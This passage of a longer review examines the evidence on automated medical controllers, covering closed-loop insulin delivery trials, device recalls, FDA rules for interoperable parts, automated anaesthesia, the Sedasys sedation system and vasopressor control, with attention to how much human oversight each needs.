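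The safety case for a vasopressor controller relies on a clinician even if the software detects every fault immediately, because the fallback, a fixed dose, may be safe for only a few minutes. The clinician must be close by, notice the alarm and be able to take over. The clinician does not need to approve each dose change while the controller is working. If four out of 20 nurses failed to take over in time during testing, the manufacturer would need a fallback that lasts longer, a better alarm or a narrower use for the device, rather than an approval button, which would not solve the problem.

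Design-stage evidence can justify operating a device without a human overseer if testing has established a limit on the harm a fault can cause, the device detects the fault itself, and the fallback stays safe for as long as the patient might be unattended. All of these conditions must hold for the most vulnerable patients the device is meant for. An overnight insulin system can plausibly meet them for many faults, but automated anaesthesia currently cannot because its fallback assumes an anaesthetist is present.

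An assurance case contains no evidence about hazards that nobody identified, so even a manufacturer whose case never relies on the user has good reason to provide a stop button. The manufacturer should count the button as a safeguard for a known hazard only if tests have shown that people press it in time.

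## What trials and recalls show about automated insulin delivery

Most of the closed-loop trials that Rokach counted concern insulin, so automated insulin delivery offers the best chance to compare what engineers promise with what happens to patients. The evidence comes from randomised trials, databases of ordinary users, and the notices that companies and regulators issue when a product goes wrong.

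### How the controller chooses a dose

A person with type 1 diabetes needs a small, steady supply of *basal* insulin even when not eating. An ordinary pump delivers it on a programmed schedule. An automated system forecasts glucose and adjusts the basal rate accordingly, suspending delivery when it predicts low glucose. Most current systems also give extra *correction* doses when glucose is heading too high.

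Suppose the sensor reads 150 mg/dL and glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will reach 90 in half an hour. The controller would therefore reduce insulin delivery, whereas a patient who looked only at the 150 might take a little more insulin. If glucose were falling by 3 mg/dL a minute, the forecast would be 60, and the controller would stop insulin delivery.

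A correction dose has to allow for insulin that is still working. If glucose is 220, the target is 120 and one unit lowers glucose by 50, the patient needs 2 units. But if 1.5 units from lunch have yet to act, the controller should give only 0.5. People who correct a high reading by hand often forget this and end up with low glucose a few hours later.

The three main types of controller handle the delay in insulin's action differently. In a PID controller, the problem is the integral term, which adds up past gaps between glucose and its target. After two hours at 3 mmol/L above target, that term has reached 6. When glucose returns to target, the proportional term drops to zero but the integral term is still 6, so the controller keeps giving extra insulin until glucose has spent some time below target. Engineers therefore cap the integral term or subtract the insulin still active.

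Model predictive control includes the delay in its equations, so it can reduce insulin early. Its doses can be wrong when the equations are, and a patient with a fever may need far more insulin than they predict. Fuzzy logic uses rules instead of equations for the body. It might treat a reading of 170 as 30% "normal" and 70% "high", and if its rules add no insulin at normal and 1 unit at high, it gives 0.7 extra units. A diabetes nurse can read and criticise such rules, but someone has to write enough of them to cover unusual cases.

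The choice of system may matter less than one would expect. Patients spend roughly 70 to 75% of their time in the target range across different devices and algorithms, according to an editorial by Sue Brown, who led one of the main trials, cited in Drug Topics' *Open source automated insulin delivery systems may lead to glycemic control*. These comparisons are between separate trials with different patients, so they can't rule out a modest advantage for one type of system, but they suggest that slow insulin and unpredictable meals limit all types.

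### The main trials in type 1 diabetes

*Time in range* is the percentage of time that the sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Most trials use it as a main outcome, along with *glycated haemoglobin* (HbA1c), a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. A *severe low* is one that leaves the patient unconscious or too confused to treat it without help. The trials also count cases of ketoacidosis, the acid build-up that too little insulin can cause.

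Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 112 patients to Control-IQ, a hybrid system made by Tandem Diabetes Care, and 56 to a pump and a sensor with no automatic link between them. The patients were at least 14 years old and used the systems for 26 weeks. Control-IQ has a separate safety module for preventing low glucose, gives correction doses automatically and increases basal insulin overnight to bring glucose close to normal by morning. Relative to the control group, time in range rose by 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day, and HbA1c fell by 0.33 percentage points.

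The benefit was greatest overnight, when patients were least able to supervise the system. Between midnight and 6 a.m., the automated group spent 76% of the time in range and the control group 59%, compared with 70% and 59% during the day. The automated group also spent less of the night below 70 mg/dL (1.4% against 2.4%). The researchers deliberately ran the trial without remote monitoring. This is good evidence that an insulin controller can work without a human in the loop, though glucose is easier to control at night because hardly anyone eats. Some of the reduction in low glucose might have come from automatic suspension alone, which the control group's pumps lacked.

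Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested the iLet bionic pancreas, which leaves even less to the user. It needs only body weight to start, then calculates every dose, and the user can't change any of them. Users describe each meal as usual, larger or smaller. The researchers assigned 219 people aged 6 or over to the device and 107 to their usual treatment with a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, HbA1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the device than with usual treatment. The comparison was fairly demanding because 30% of the control group already used a hybrid closed-loop system.

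The third trial, CREATE, tested software that patients had developed themselves. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 44 children and adults to an open-source system and 53 to a pump with a separate sensor. In the last two weeks of the 24-week trial, the automated group spent 14 percentage points more time in range after adjustment, partly because the control group's time in range fell.

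Young children are a harder test because they can't recognise low blood glucose or operate a pump. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a 13-week trial by Wadwa and colleagues in children aged 2 to 5, with 68 using Control-IQ and 34 receiving standard care. Time in range rose by 12.4 percentage points relative to standard care. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* reports the harms from the same trial.

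| Trial | Time in range, automated group | Time in range, control group | Severe lows, automated / control | Ketoacidosis, automated / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ, ages 14–71 | 61% → 71% | 59% → 59% | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Bionic pancreas, ages 6–79 | 51% → 65% | 51% → 54% | 10 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Open-source system, ages 7–70 | 61% → 71% | 58% → 55% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Control-IQ, ages 2–5 | 57% → 69% | 55% → 56% | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

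The first, second and fourth trials put about twice as many patients in the automated group as in the control group. Among the young children, the automated group had two episodes of severe low blood sugar and the control group had one, so the rates were about the same.

The improvement in glucose control is among the best-established findings in this field. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials of Control-IQ and found an average gain of 11.75 percentage points in time in range, but no significant reduction in daytime lows. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* reports a similar gain among more than 9,000 users, with readings below 70 mg/dL staying at about 1%. That analysis included only people with 12 consecutive months of use, so it leaves out anyone who had trouble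 with the system and stopped using it in the first year.

### What a trial with no severe lows can rule out

Nobody in Brown's trial had a severe low, but this does not mean that the risk was zero. If severe lows happen independently at a constant rate of λ per person-year, the chance of seeing none in T person-years is

P(0) = e^(−λT)

The highest event rate reasonably compatible with seeing no events is the rate λ at which the chance of seeing none over exposure T, e^(−λT), is 5%. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper 95% bound is therefore about 3/T, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

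The closed-loop group had 20,571 days of follow-up, or 56.3 person-years. The upper bound on the rate of severe lows is 3 / 56.3 = 0.053, so the true rate could have been as high as 5.3 per 100 users a year. At that rate, 30,000 users would have about 1,600 severe lows a year.

Six of the 112 Control-IQ users had had a severe low in the year before the trial. At that rate, about three would have had one during the trial, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 20. The absence of severe lows is therefore only weak evidence that Control-IQ prevents them. CREATE followed its automated group for about 20 person-years, so its upper bound on the rate of severe lows is roughly 15 per 100 users a year.

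In the bionic pancreas trial, severe hypoglycemia occurred at a rate of 17.7 events per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 without it. Russell and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant and that both rates were below the 24.1 found in a large American registry. But with only 13 events, the lack of significance means very little. By a rough calculation, the true rate with the device could be anywhere from half to six times the control rate. The trial showed that the device improved average glucose, but it was too small to determine whether the device makes severe hypoglycemia more or less common.

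A trial would need 3,000 person-years with no severe events, or 6,000 people for six months, to bring the upper bound down to one severe event per 1,000 users a year. Manufacturers are unlikely to run a trial that large before release.

The rule also assumes that one patient's risk is independent of another's, which can be false when patients use the same software. In March 2019, during Brown's trial, a software error was found in Control-IQ. In certain circumstances, the error stopped insulin for up to several hours or caused a wrong dose when delivery restarted. The researchers suspended automatic control for 33 patients, who ran their pumps by hand for a median of 14 days until an update was ready. No one was seriously harmed. The fault was in the controller itself, had gone undetected in all the testing before the trial, and could have affected every user at once.

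Time in range is also measured by the same sensor that guides the controller. If the sensor reads too high or too low, the controller can keep the readings in range while the patient's actual glucose is out of range, and the result will still count as success. HbA1c comes from a blood sample and doesn't depend on the sensor, so its fall in these trials is reassuring. But it reflects average glucose, and one dangerous night would hardly change it.

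Trial patients may also differ from later users. In Brown's trial, 79% already used a pump and 70% a glucose sensor, and all attended university clinics. Pregnancy calls for a narrower glucose range (63 to 140 mg/dL), and *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* notes that closed-loop systems have had little testing in pregnant patients.

### Type 2 diabetes

Most people with diabetes have type 2, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Many eventually need to take insulin. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) reports on 319 adults who were all given a glucose sensor, two-thirds of whom were also assigned to automated delivery. Over 13 weeks, HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points in the automated group and 0.3 in the control group. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with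 automation and barely changed without it. One patient in the automated group had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

Tandem paid for the trial, which tested a version of Control-IQ called Control-IQ+. The FDA cleared Control-IQ+ for adults with type 2 diabetes in February 2025, according to Healio's *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes* (2025). The trial lasted only thirteen weeks, but people may use the treatment for decades. Roy Beck, one of the researchers, told Healio that longer studies could now follow the system in ordinary use.

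*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found an average gain in time in range of 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. The trials averaged fewer than 80 people each, so although the pooled result is good evidence of better glucose control, it provides little evidence about rare harm.

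### Systems that nobody tells about meals

In a fully closed system, nobody announces meals, so the controller can respond to a meal only after it detects a rise in glucose. The insulin it then gives takes more time to act. Giving too little leaves glucose high for hours, but a large dose may still be acting after the food has been absorbed.

*Fully closed-loop control with ultra-rapid versus standard insulin lispro* shows how poorly an automated system can control glucose after a meal it isn't told about. Seventeen adults with type 1 diabetes spent two eight-hour sessions on CamAPS FX and ate a standard meal at 11 a.m. without announcing it. With standard lispro, their glucose was in range for only 40% of the session. With ultra-rapid lispro, the figure was 49%, a difference that could have been chance in a study this small. Low glucose was rare with either insulin, so most of the time out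 of range was spent too high.

Other results look much better. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a review, describes a study of 16 adolescents at a residential camp who spent three days each counting carbohydrates, roughly describing meals, and announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three conditions. These figures cover whole days, including nights, whereas the eight-hour sessions centred on one meal, and three days at a camp is not much like ordinary life. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues studied adults at home in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*. They had everyone announce meals for 12 weeks, then randomised them to continue or stop. The review presents the preliminary results as further support for doing without announcements.

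Full automation is easier to start with in type 2 diabetes, because the patient's own insulin covers part of the meal. In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy*, 26 adults on dialysis used a fully closed system for 20 days and their usual insulin for another 20. They spent 53% of the time between 5.6 and 10 mmol/L (about 100 to 180 mg/dL) with the closed loop and 38% with their usual insulin. Both figures are low compared with the other trials, partly because the range was narrower and partly because these patients were ill and difficult to treat. They couldn't see their sensor readings during the usual-treatment period, so some of the advantage may come from the sensor instead of the controller. Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) also masked the readings in the comparison period of their trial, *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery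 in adults with type 2 diabetes*.

*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that one patient in the dialysis trial had severe hypoglycemia during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running. The controller should not be blamed for this episode, but it still matters because every real system spends some time switched off or disconnected, and the patient still has diabetes during those hours.

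Companies are moving ahead with fully closed-loop systems without waiting for long trials. CamDiab's fully closed mode for type 1 diabetes, CamAPS Liberty, received its European CE mark in January 2026, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*. DISN UK's *World's first commercially available fully closed loop algorithm* describes it as the first such algorithm on sale. In type 2 diabetes, Insulet reported that 24 people spent 24% more time in range on its fully closed system than on injections, according to MedTech Dive. Insulet's main trial will enrol up to 350 adults, and Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D* reported the first enrolment. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* sets out plans for a 26-week trial with 244 participants.

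Companies use "fully closed" to mean different things. CamDiab uses it for a system that needs no carbohydrate counts or mealtime doses. Insulet also wants to remove the clinician, so that nobody has to choose the starting settings or adjust them later. A regulator's approval of one kind would not answer the main safety question about the other.

### Systems that users build themselves

People who build their own insulin delivery systems have no manufacturer's safety case to rely on. The Hospitalist reports that the FDA warned against using unapproved devices or algorithms in 2019.

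Their results have nonetheless been good. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had set up the Loop app, and their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. The participants had an average HbA1c of 6.8% and had chosen a demanding project, and there was no control group. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* found that earlier studies were all small, self-reported or uncontrolled.

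CREATE supplied the missing randomised evidence, but for a setup slightly different from those enthusiasts build themselves. It tested a particular version of the software with a particular pump and sensor, and most participants had never used automated delivery. The trial therefore supports the algorithm, but it can't show what happens when a user changes a setting in the code or connects an old pump through a home-made radio link.

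*I spend more time on the ecosystem than on the disease* draws on nine interviews with three Danish users to describe the work of running an automated insulin delivery system. Some needed one device to carry the sensor's signal to the phone and another to carry the phone's commands to the pump, and all the devices had to stay within range of each other. The study divides the work into maintaining these connections and modifying the system. Modifying it means studying one's own data and changing how the algorithm behaves. These users approve hardly any doses, but they do the system's engineering and maintenance, and a less capable user could do both badly.

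The boundary between user-built systems and commercial products has since become less clear. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app derived from the users' Loop project, under its existing rules for this type of controller.

### The FDA's route for interoperable parts

Those rules let a company submit a sensor, a pump or a controller separately instead of a complete system. The FDA has created a category for each: the integrated continuous glucose monitor, the alternate controller enabled pump (a pump that can accept commands from another company's software) and the interoperable automated glycemic controller. All are in class II, the middle tier of American device regulation, and each has *special controls*, requirements written for that type of product.

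The sensor's controls are mostly about accuracy. The sensor must meet numerical limits at low, normal and high glucose, and in the clinical study it must never read below 70 mg/dL when the patient's glucose is above 180, or above 180 when the patient's glucose is below 70. The pump has to deliver accurately and communicate reliably. The controller's manufacturer has to specify which sensors and pumps are good enough to connect to it, provide clinical data and tests with users, keep a log of critical events, and show that treatment stays safe when a connection drops and when it returns.

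None of these controls requires anyone to approve a dose. They come close to writing the safe-design argument into law, and they make the fallback mode from the previous section a condition of sale. Safety still depends partly on the user, so the manufacturer must demonstrate through testing that people can operate the device safely.

A drawback of separate approval is that if three companies make the three parts, a fault may lie in how two parts interact, and each company sees only some of the complaints. The accuracy limits also apply only to the sensors in the manufacturer's study, so they do not guarantee that a batch made three years later will be as accurate.

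### What has gone wrong since 2024

Several notices since 2024 illustrate both weaknesses. (A recall need not mean that people send the product back. It can be a warning or a software update.)

| Product and date | Fault | Effect on automatic control | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem's iPhone app, 2024 | The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery | The controller worked until the pump lost power, and then all insulin stopped | The pump's battery warning, if the user was awake to charge it |
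| Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, July 2024 | Some sensors read too high | A controller using them would give too much insulin | A finger-prick test, or symptoms of a low |
| Dexcom's handheld receivers, 2025 | The speaker could fail, leaving alerts silent | None, because the receiver only displays readings | Looking at the screen, or a second device with working alerts |
| Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors, November 2025 | Some sensors read too low for long periods | A controller using them would withhold insulin | A finger-prick test, or symptoms of high glucose |

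The last of these was the most serious. Abbott had received reports of severe injuries and deaths that might be connected with the false readings. Many people who wear these sensors choose their own insulin doses or take no insulin, so the number of reports does not measure the harm from automatic control. But Libre 3 sensors also supply readings to closed-loop systems, including CamAPS HX, the fully closed system in the Cambridge trials.

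After a falsely low glucose reading, the patient eats sugar they don't need or skips a dose, and the controller cuts the insulin. Requiring the patient to approve each adjustment would not have helped, because the patient would have seen the same wrong number. Approval also would not protect against a falsely high reading, which is the stuck-sensor problem from the previous section.

An independent measurement, in practice a finger-prick test, does help, but people on these systems seldom do one. In Brown's trial, the median in the closed-loop group was 0.21 tests a day, or about one every five days, and a quarter of the group tested less than once in 12 days. This was sensible, since the sensor replaces routine testing and spares people sore fingers. But it weakens any safety case that relies on finger-pricks to reveal a drifting sensor.

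None of the four faults was in the dosing algorithm. The Tandem app fault is the most awkward for supporters of safe design, because an accessory meant to display information and help the user ended up shutting down a pump that was otherwise working. The design detected the failing battery, but a person had to act on the warning. The notices give no reliable count of users affected, so they can't be used to estimate how often such faults happen.

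### What the user still does

ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) reports a commentary's conclusion, based on the type 2 trial, that the technology works but needs attentiveness and problem solving. Much of that effort concerns the *infusion set*, the tube and small cannula that carry insulin from the pump into the skin. The cannula can kink, leak or fall out. The sensor then shows glucose rising, and the controller increases the dose, but the extra insulin doesn't reach the body either. The software may also count the lost insulin as active and deliver less later.

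In Brown's trial, infusion set failures caused the one case of ketoacidosis and almost all of the 13 milder episodes of high glucose or ketones in the automated group. In the bionic pancreas trial, only device users had to report episodes of high glucose, so their 214 episodes can't be fairly compared with the control group's 2, and device users spent less time with high glucose overall. Still, nearly all of the 214 episodes came from infusion sets, and they amount to roughly one per user every three months. When a set fails, a person has to suspect the cannula, test for ketones, replace the set and perhaps inject insulin with a syringe, because no controller can do any of this.

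Somebody also has to answer alarms, charge the pump and restore lost connections. Brown's trial recorded 137 device problems, or about one per user every five months, and connectivity problems were the most common. When the bionic pancreas loses its sensor signal, it sensibly continues with a basal pattern it has already learned from that user. The user can enter finger-prick readings in the meantime, but eventually has to get the sensor working again.

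Users still have to manage meals in nearly all systems on sale, although this is becoming less work. Participants in the bionic pancreas trial announced three meals a day on average. Even CamAPS HX, which needs no announcements, has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" buttons that make the controller more or less aggressive. These let the user act on what the sensor can't yet detect, such as the start of a birthday party. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* says that researchers told participants not to use the buttons routinely.

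Software is also taking over settings that people used to choose. The bionic pancreas starts from the user's body weight instead of values chosen by a clinician, and adapts from there. In its trial, two children's glucose stayed high for long periods even though the device was giving as much insulin as its algorithm allowed. The limit that protected other users from an overdose was too low for these two. They received prescriptions for a long-acting insulin to use alongside the pump.

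## Automated control of anaesthesia, blood pressure, breathing and heart rhythm

When an insulin system fails at night, the only person who could help may be asleep. A patient under general anaesthesia is also unconscious, but an anaesthetist is in the room throughout. Trials of automated anaesthesia therefore test the controller and the anaesthetist together, and provide little evidence about the controller alone. An implanted defibrillator, by contrast, usually works with no clinician nearby.

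### How a controller keeps a patient asleep

Anaesthetists often use three drugs during an operation: propofol to make the patient unconscious, an opioid such as remifentanil to blunt the response to pain, and a muscle relaxant. Most research systems adjust propofol according to the *bispectral index* (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from electrodes on the forehead. An awake person scores close to 100, and the usual range for surgery is 40 to 60. Below 40 the anaesthesia is deeper than the patient needs, and above 60 the patient may become aware.

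*Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2020) describes one of these controllers, a PID controller. If the gap between the index and its set point is small, it changes only the remifentanil, on the assumption that the patient is reacting to pain from the surgery. If the gap is large, it changes the propofol as well.

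Suppose the set point is 50 and the surgeon makes an incision. The index rises to 55, and the controller gives more remifentanil. If the index rose to 70, the controller would also give more propofol. Once the drugs take effect, the index drops and the controller lowers the doses.

The controller sets a target concentration for each drug, and a standard mathematical model calculates the infusion rate needed to reach it. Nobody measures the actual concentration in the blood. Joosten and colleagues limited the propofol target to between 0.5 and 3 micrograms per millilitre, and the anaesthetist could override the system. The upper limit guards against an overdose if the index reads too high. The lower limit gives less protection, because a patient at that concentration could well wake up if a faulty electrode made the index read too low.

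Early automated anaesthesia systems took over only once the patient was asleep, according to ICU Management & Practice (2016), while later ones also induced anaesthesia. The system in *Chronic Alcoholism and Propofol Demand*, which sedated patients for endoscopy, took a new reading every five seconds, so no one could approve each adjustment, as with automated insulin delivery.

### What the index misses

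The index estimates consciousness from electrical activity at the front of the head. It does not directly measure pain, blood pressure or muscle relaxation. In the endoscopy study, the protocol called for a separate opioid dose if the patient coughed, because the propofol loop could not deal with coughing.

The reading can also be wrong because activity in the forehead muscles can raise it and electrical surgical instruments can interfere with it. Joosten and colleagues' controller therefore also uses the monitor's measures of signal quality and muscle activity. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that many doctors add for pain relief, can also raise the index while deepening anaesthesia. A controller without information about the ketamine would respond by giving more propofol.

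Surgery disturbs closed-loop anaesthesia much as meals disturb an insulin system. An operation may have a quiet half hour and then a few seconds of intense stimulation. An anaesthetist who sees the surgeon pick up the scalpel can give extra painkiller before the incision, while a feedback controller has to wait for the index to rise. By then the patient has responded, and the drug still needs time to work.

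### Does automation hit the target more often?

A 2026 meta-analysis in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* pooled 17 randomised trials with 1,898 patients. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) reports that closed-loop control increased the time within 10 units of the target index by 17.6 percentage points. *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* (Medical Dialogues) estimates that this adds about 20 minutes in a two-hour operation.

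Time below 40 fell by 17.2 points and time above 60 did not change, so nearly all of the gain came from avoiding unnecessarily deep anaesthesia. Medical Dialogues suggests that anaesthetists tend to keep anaesthesia too deep because they fear that a patient will wake during surgery. That seems likely, since a patient who remembers the operation will complain, but few would ever learn that their anaesthesia was too deep.

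Results vary a good deal between trials:

| Trial | What counted as on target | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese three-drug system | Adequate sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation | 87% | 65% |
| Preschool children, three centres | BIS of 40 to 60 | 80% | 74% |
| Burn surgery | BIS on target | 37% | 43% |

The first result comes from *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*. In the second trial, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, the automated group also spent about half as much time too lightly anaesthetised, a reduction the pooled adult trials did not find. In the third, *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, the software adjusted the painkiller according to a different signal, the Analgesia Nociception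 Index. The difference in time on target could easily have been chance, and both groups spent more than half the time below 40, so automating one drug evidently does not fix the dosing of another.

Automation may also make care more consistent. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (Seger and Cannesson, 2020) describes a multicentre trial in which control of the index and heart rate differed significantly between hospitals when anaesthetists gave the drugs by hand, but hardly at all when a controller gave them.

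In all of these studies, the controller steers by the index and the researchers then judge it by the same index. The insulin trials partly avoided this weakness because HbA1c provides a separate check on the sensor, but depth of anaesthesia has no equivalent blood test.

### Drug use and what happens to patients

The 2026 analysis found no difference in propofol or vasopressor use, even though a system that avoids deep anaesthesia might be expected to use less propofol. A smaller, earlier meta-analysis, which Seger and Cannesson cite, found that automated systems used less sedative.

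Patients wake slightly sooner under automated control. In the 2026 analysis, doctors could remove the breathing tube 1.7 minutes earlier on average. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration* (Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, 2024) pooled 32 trials of various drugs and found that recovery was 1.3 minutes faster after automated propofol and 9 minutes faster after automated muscle relaxants. Spataru and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes, and most of the trials had a moderate or high risk of bias. Few patients would notice waking a minute or two sooner, though the time saved might help a busy hospital.

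Automation may help prevent the trouble with memory or concentration that some older patients have after surgery. Joosten and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people aged 60 or over to manual care or to automated care, with separate controllers for anaesthetic drugs, fluids and ventilation. A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point test of thinking and memory had dropped by 1 point in the manual group and had not changed in the automated group (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0 to 3).

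The effect is small, and the automated group had other advantages. The investigators looked after every patient in that group, while colleagues outside the study looked after the manual group. Every patient in the automated group also had an arterial line and continuous cardiac output monitoring, which were optional in the manual group. Any benefit could have come from the extra monitoring or the more motivated doctors. Joosten and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the three controllers. Several members of the team also had financial ties to companies that make such equipment, although those companies did not fund the trial.

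A machine that keeps the bispectral index between 40 and 60 more reliably will also do little for patients if staying in that range does little for them. *Depth of anaesthesia and mortality after cardiac or noncardiac surgery* (Payne, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2023) notes that recent randomised trials failed to show that using brain-wave monitoring to guide lighter anaesthesia reduces deaths. *Bispectral Index-guided Anesthesia for Older Patients Having Noncardiac Surgery* (2025) reports a trial at 21 Chinese hospitals and likewise starts from a lack of robust evidence that monitoring the index improves outcomes.

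The trials are too small to show whether automated control causes rare harm. In the Japanese trial, 54 of 60 patients under automated control and all 60 under manual control had an adverse event, so most of these events must have been minor. If about half of the 1,898 patients in the pooled trials had automated control and none was seriously harmed by it, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 300, by the rule of three.

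### Controlling the exhaled gas

Many operations use an inhaled anaesthetic such as sevoflurane instead of propofol. The anaesthesia machine measures the concentration of anaesthetic in the gas the patient breathes out at the end of each breath. This *end-tidal* gas comes from deep in the lungs, so its concentration is close to that in the blood and, after a few minutes, is a good estimate of the concentration in the brain.

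If the anaesthetist sets a target of 2% and the reading is 1.6%, the machine adds vapour or increases the flow of fresh gas, then eases off as the reading approaches 2%. Without automatic control, the anaesthetist would turn the dials and recheck the reading, often several times.

This loop controls the amount of drug, while the BIS loop is meant to control the drug's effect. Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, make a similar distinction for devices that stimulate the nervous system. Some signals show whether the patient is getting better, some show that the body has responded, and others, like a drug concentration, show only that the dose has reached the patient.

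Anaesthetic concentration is a more reliable signal because forehead muscles and ketamine do not affect it. The machine adjusts the dial, but the anaesthetist still makes most of the judgements. The machine will hold a frail 85-year-old at 2% even if that is too much, and it will not respond to an incision unless the anaesthetist raises the target.

That may help explain why US regulators accepted this kind of loop first. In 2020, Seger and Cannesson wrote that no truly automated anaesthesia system had approval in the United States, although closed-loop delivery of inhaled anaesthetics was already on sale in some other markets. The FDA approved GE's end-tidal control software in 2022 through premarket approval, its most demanding route, used for the highest-risk devices.

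Intravenous systems have progressed more slowly. On an undated page, the European anaesthesiology society ESAIC calls them "just out of reach" commercially. One of its experts, Professor Struys, thinks doctors will trust them after seeing automation handle fluids and blood pressure. Japan is further along. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a trial with 79 patients, tested a machine that manages fluids. For the ordinary anaesthesia, the researchers used a separate robotic system, Nihon Kohden's AsisTIVA, which gave the propofol, remifentanil and muscle relaxant.

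### Sedasys

Sedasys came closer than any other product to removing the need for an anaesthetist in the room. Johnson & Johnson designed it so that endoscopy teams could use propofol sedation for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy without an anaesthetist giving the drug.

The main danger is that too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing. Sedasys monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset, and treated a slow or missing response as a sign of too much sedation. If any of these signs were bad, it reduced or stopped the propofol. It could not raise the dose above what the clinician had chosen, so it worked more like an automatic brake than like the BIS controllers.

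The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010 and approved it in 2013 with tight conditions. The approval covered only minimal to moderate sedation in relatively healthy adults having one of the two procedures. Staff had to be trained to rescue an oversedated patient, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. This was a form of graded oversight, because the machine could reduce the dose without anyone's approval but skilled help had to be nearby.

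The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed the device on serious safety grounds. Patients vary widely in their response to propofol, and a lightly sedated patient can become deeply sedated within minutes and need help to breathe, which an endoscopy nurse may have had little practice in giving. Anaesthetists also had a financial reason to object, because they earned a good deal from endoscopy.

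Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in 2016. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* attributes the withdrawal to low uptake. (Its comparison table seems to have swapped the entries for Sedasys and McSleepy, a research system, since it lists McSleepy as the approved and withdrawn product.) According to the table, the sedation device led to fewer drops in oxygen and faster recovery in routine procedures, but could not manage deep sedation or respond to emergencies.

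The withdrawal of Sedasys is poor evidence that automated sedation is unsafe, or that doctors drove a safe product off the market to protect their incomes, though people sometimes cite it as proof of one or the other. It may have failed commercially because it offered too little. Many endoscopists prefer deeper sedation than Sedasys could legally provide, and a clinic that still had to keep an anaesthesia professional nearby would have saved less money than expected. Low sales also meant that few patients were sedated with the machine, so its record cannot rule out a rare but fatal fault.

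### Blood pressure

Anaesthesia and serious illness can both lower blood pressure. Doctors treat this with vasopressors, but doing so by hand is slow. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, report that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to low pressure, and that patients on noradrenaline are outside their target range about half the time. Several of these researchers also worked on the 2026 meta-analysis of anaesthesia.

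One of the simpler controllers in their review, for women having a caesarean under spinal anaesthesia, sets the infusion with this rule:

rate = (10 − error) × 3 mL per hour

The error is the percentage by which blood pressure is above its target, so it is negative when pressure is below target. The pump runs at 30 mL an hour when pressure is at the target, 45 mL an hour when it is 5% below, and its maximum of 60 mL an hour when it is 10% below. The pump stops when pressure is 10% above target.

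Controllers differ in how well they hold the target. Researchers often report the median size of the gap between the measured pressure and the target, as a percentage of the target:

| Controller | Typical gap | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| On–off, which starts the drug below target and stops it above | 6% | Pressure swings up and down; staff had to interrupt it in 7 of 60 patients |
| Proportional, as in the rule above | 4–5% | Small doses every minute worked better than a steady infusion |
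| PID, for major surgery and intensive care | 3–5% | Uses a pressure sensor inside an artery |
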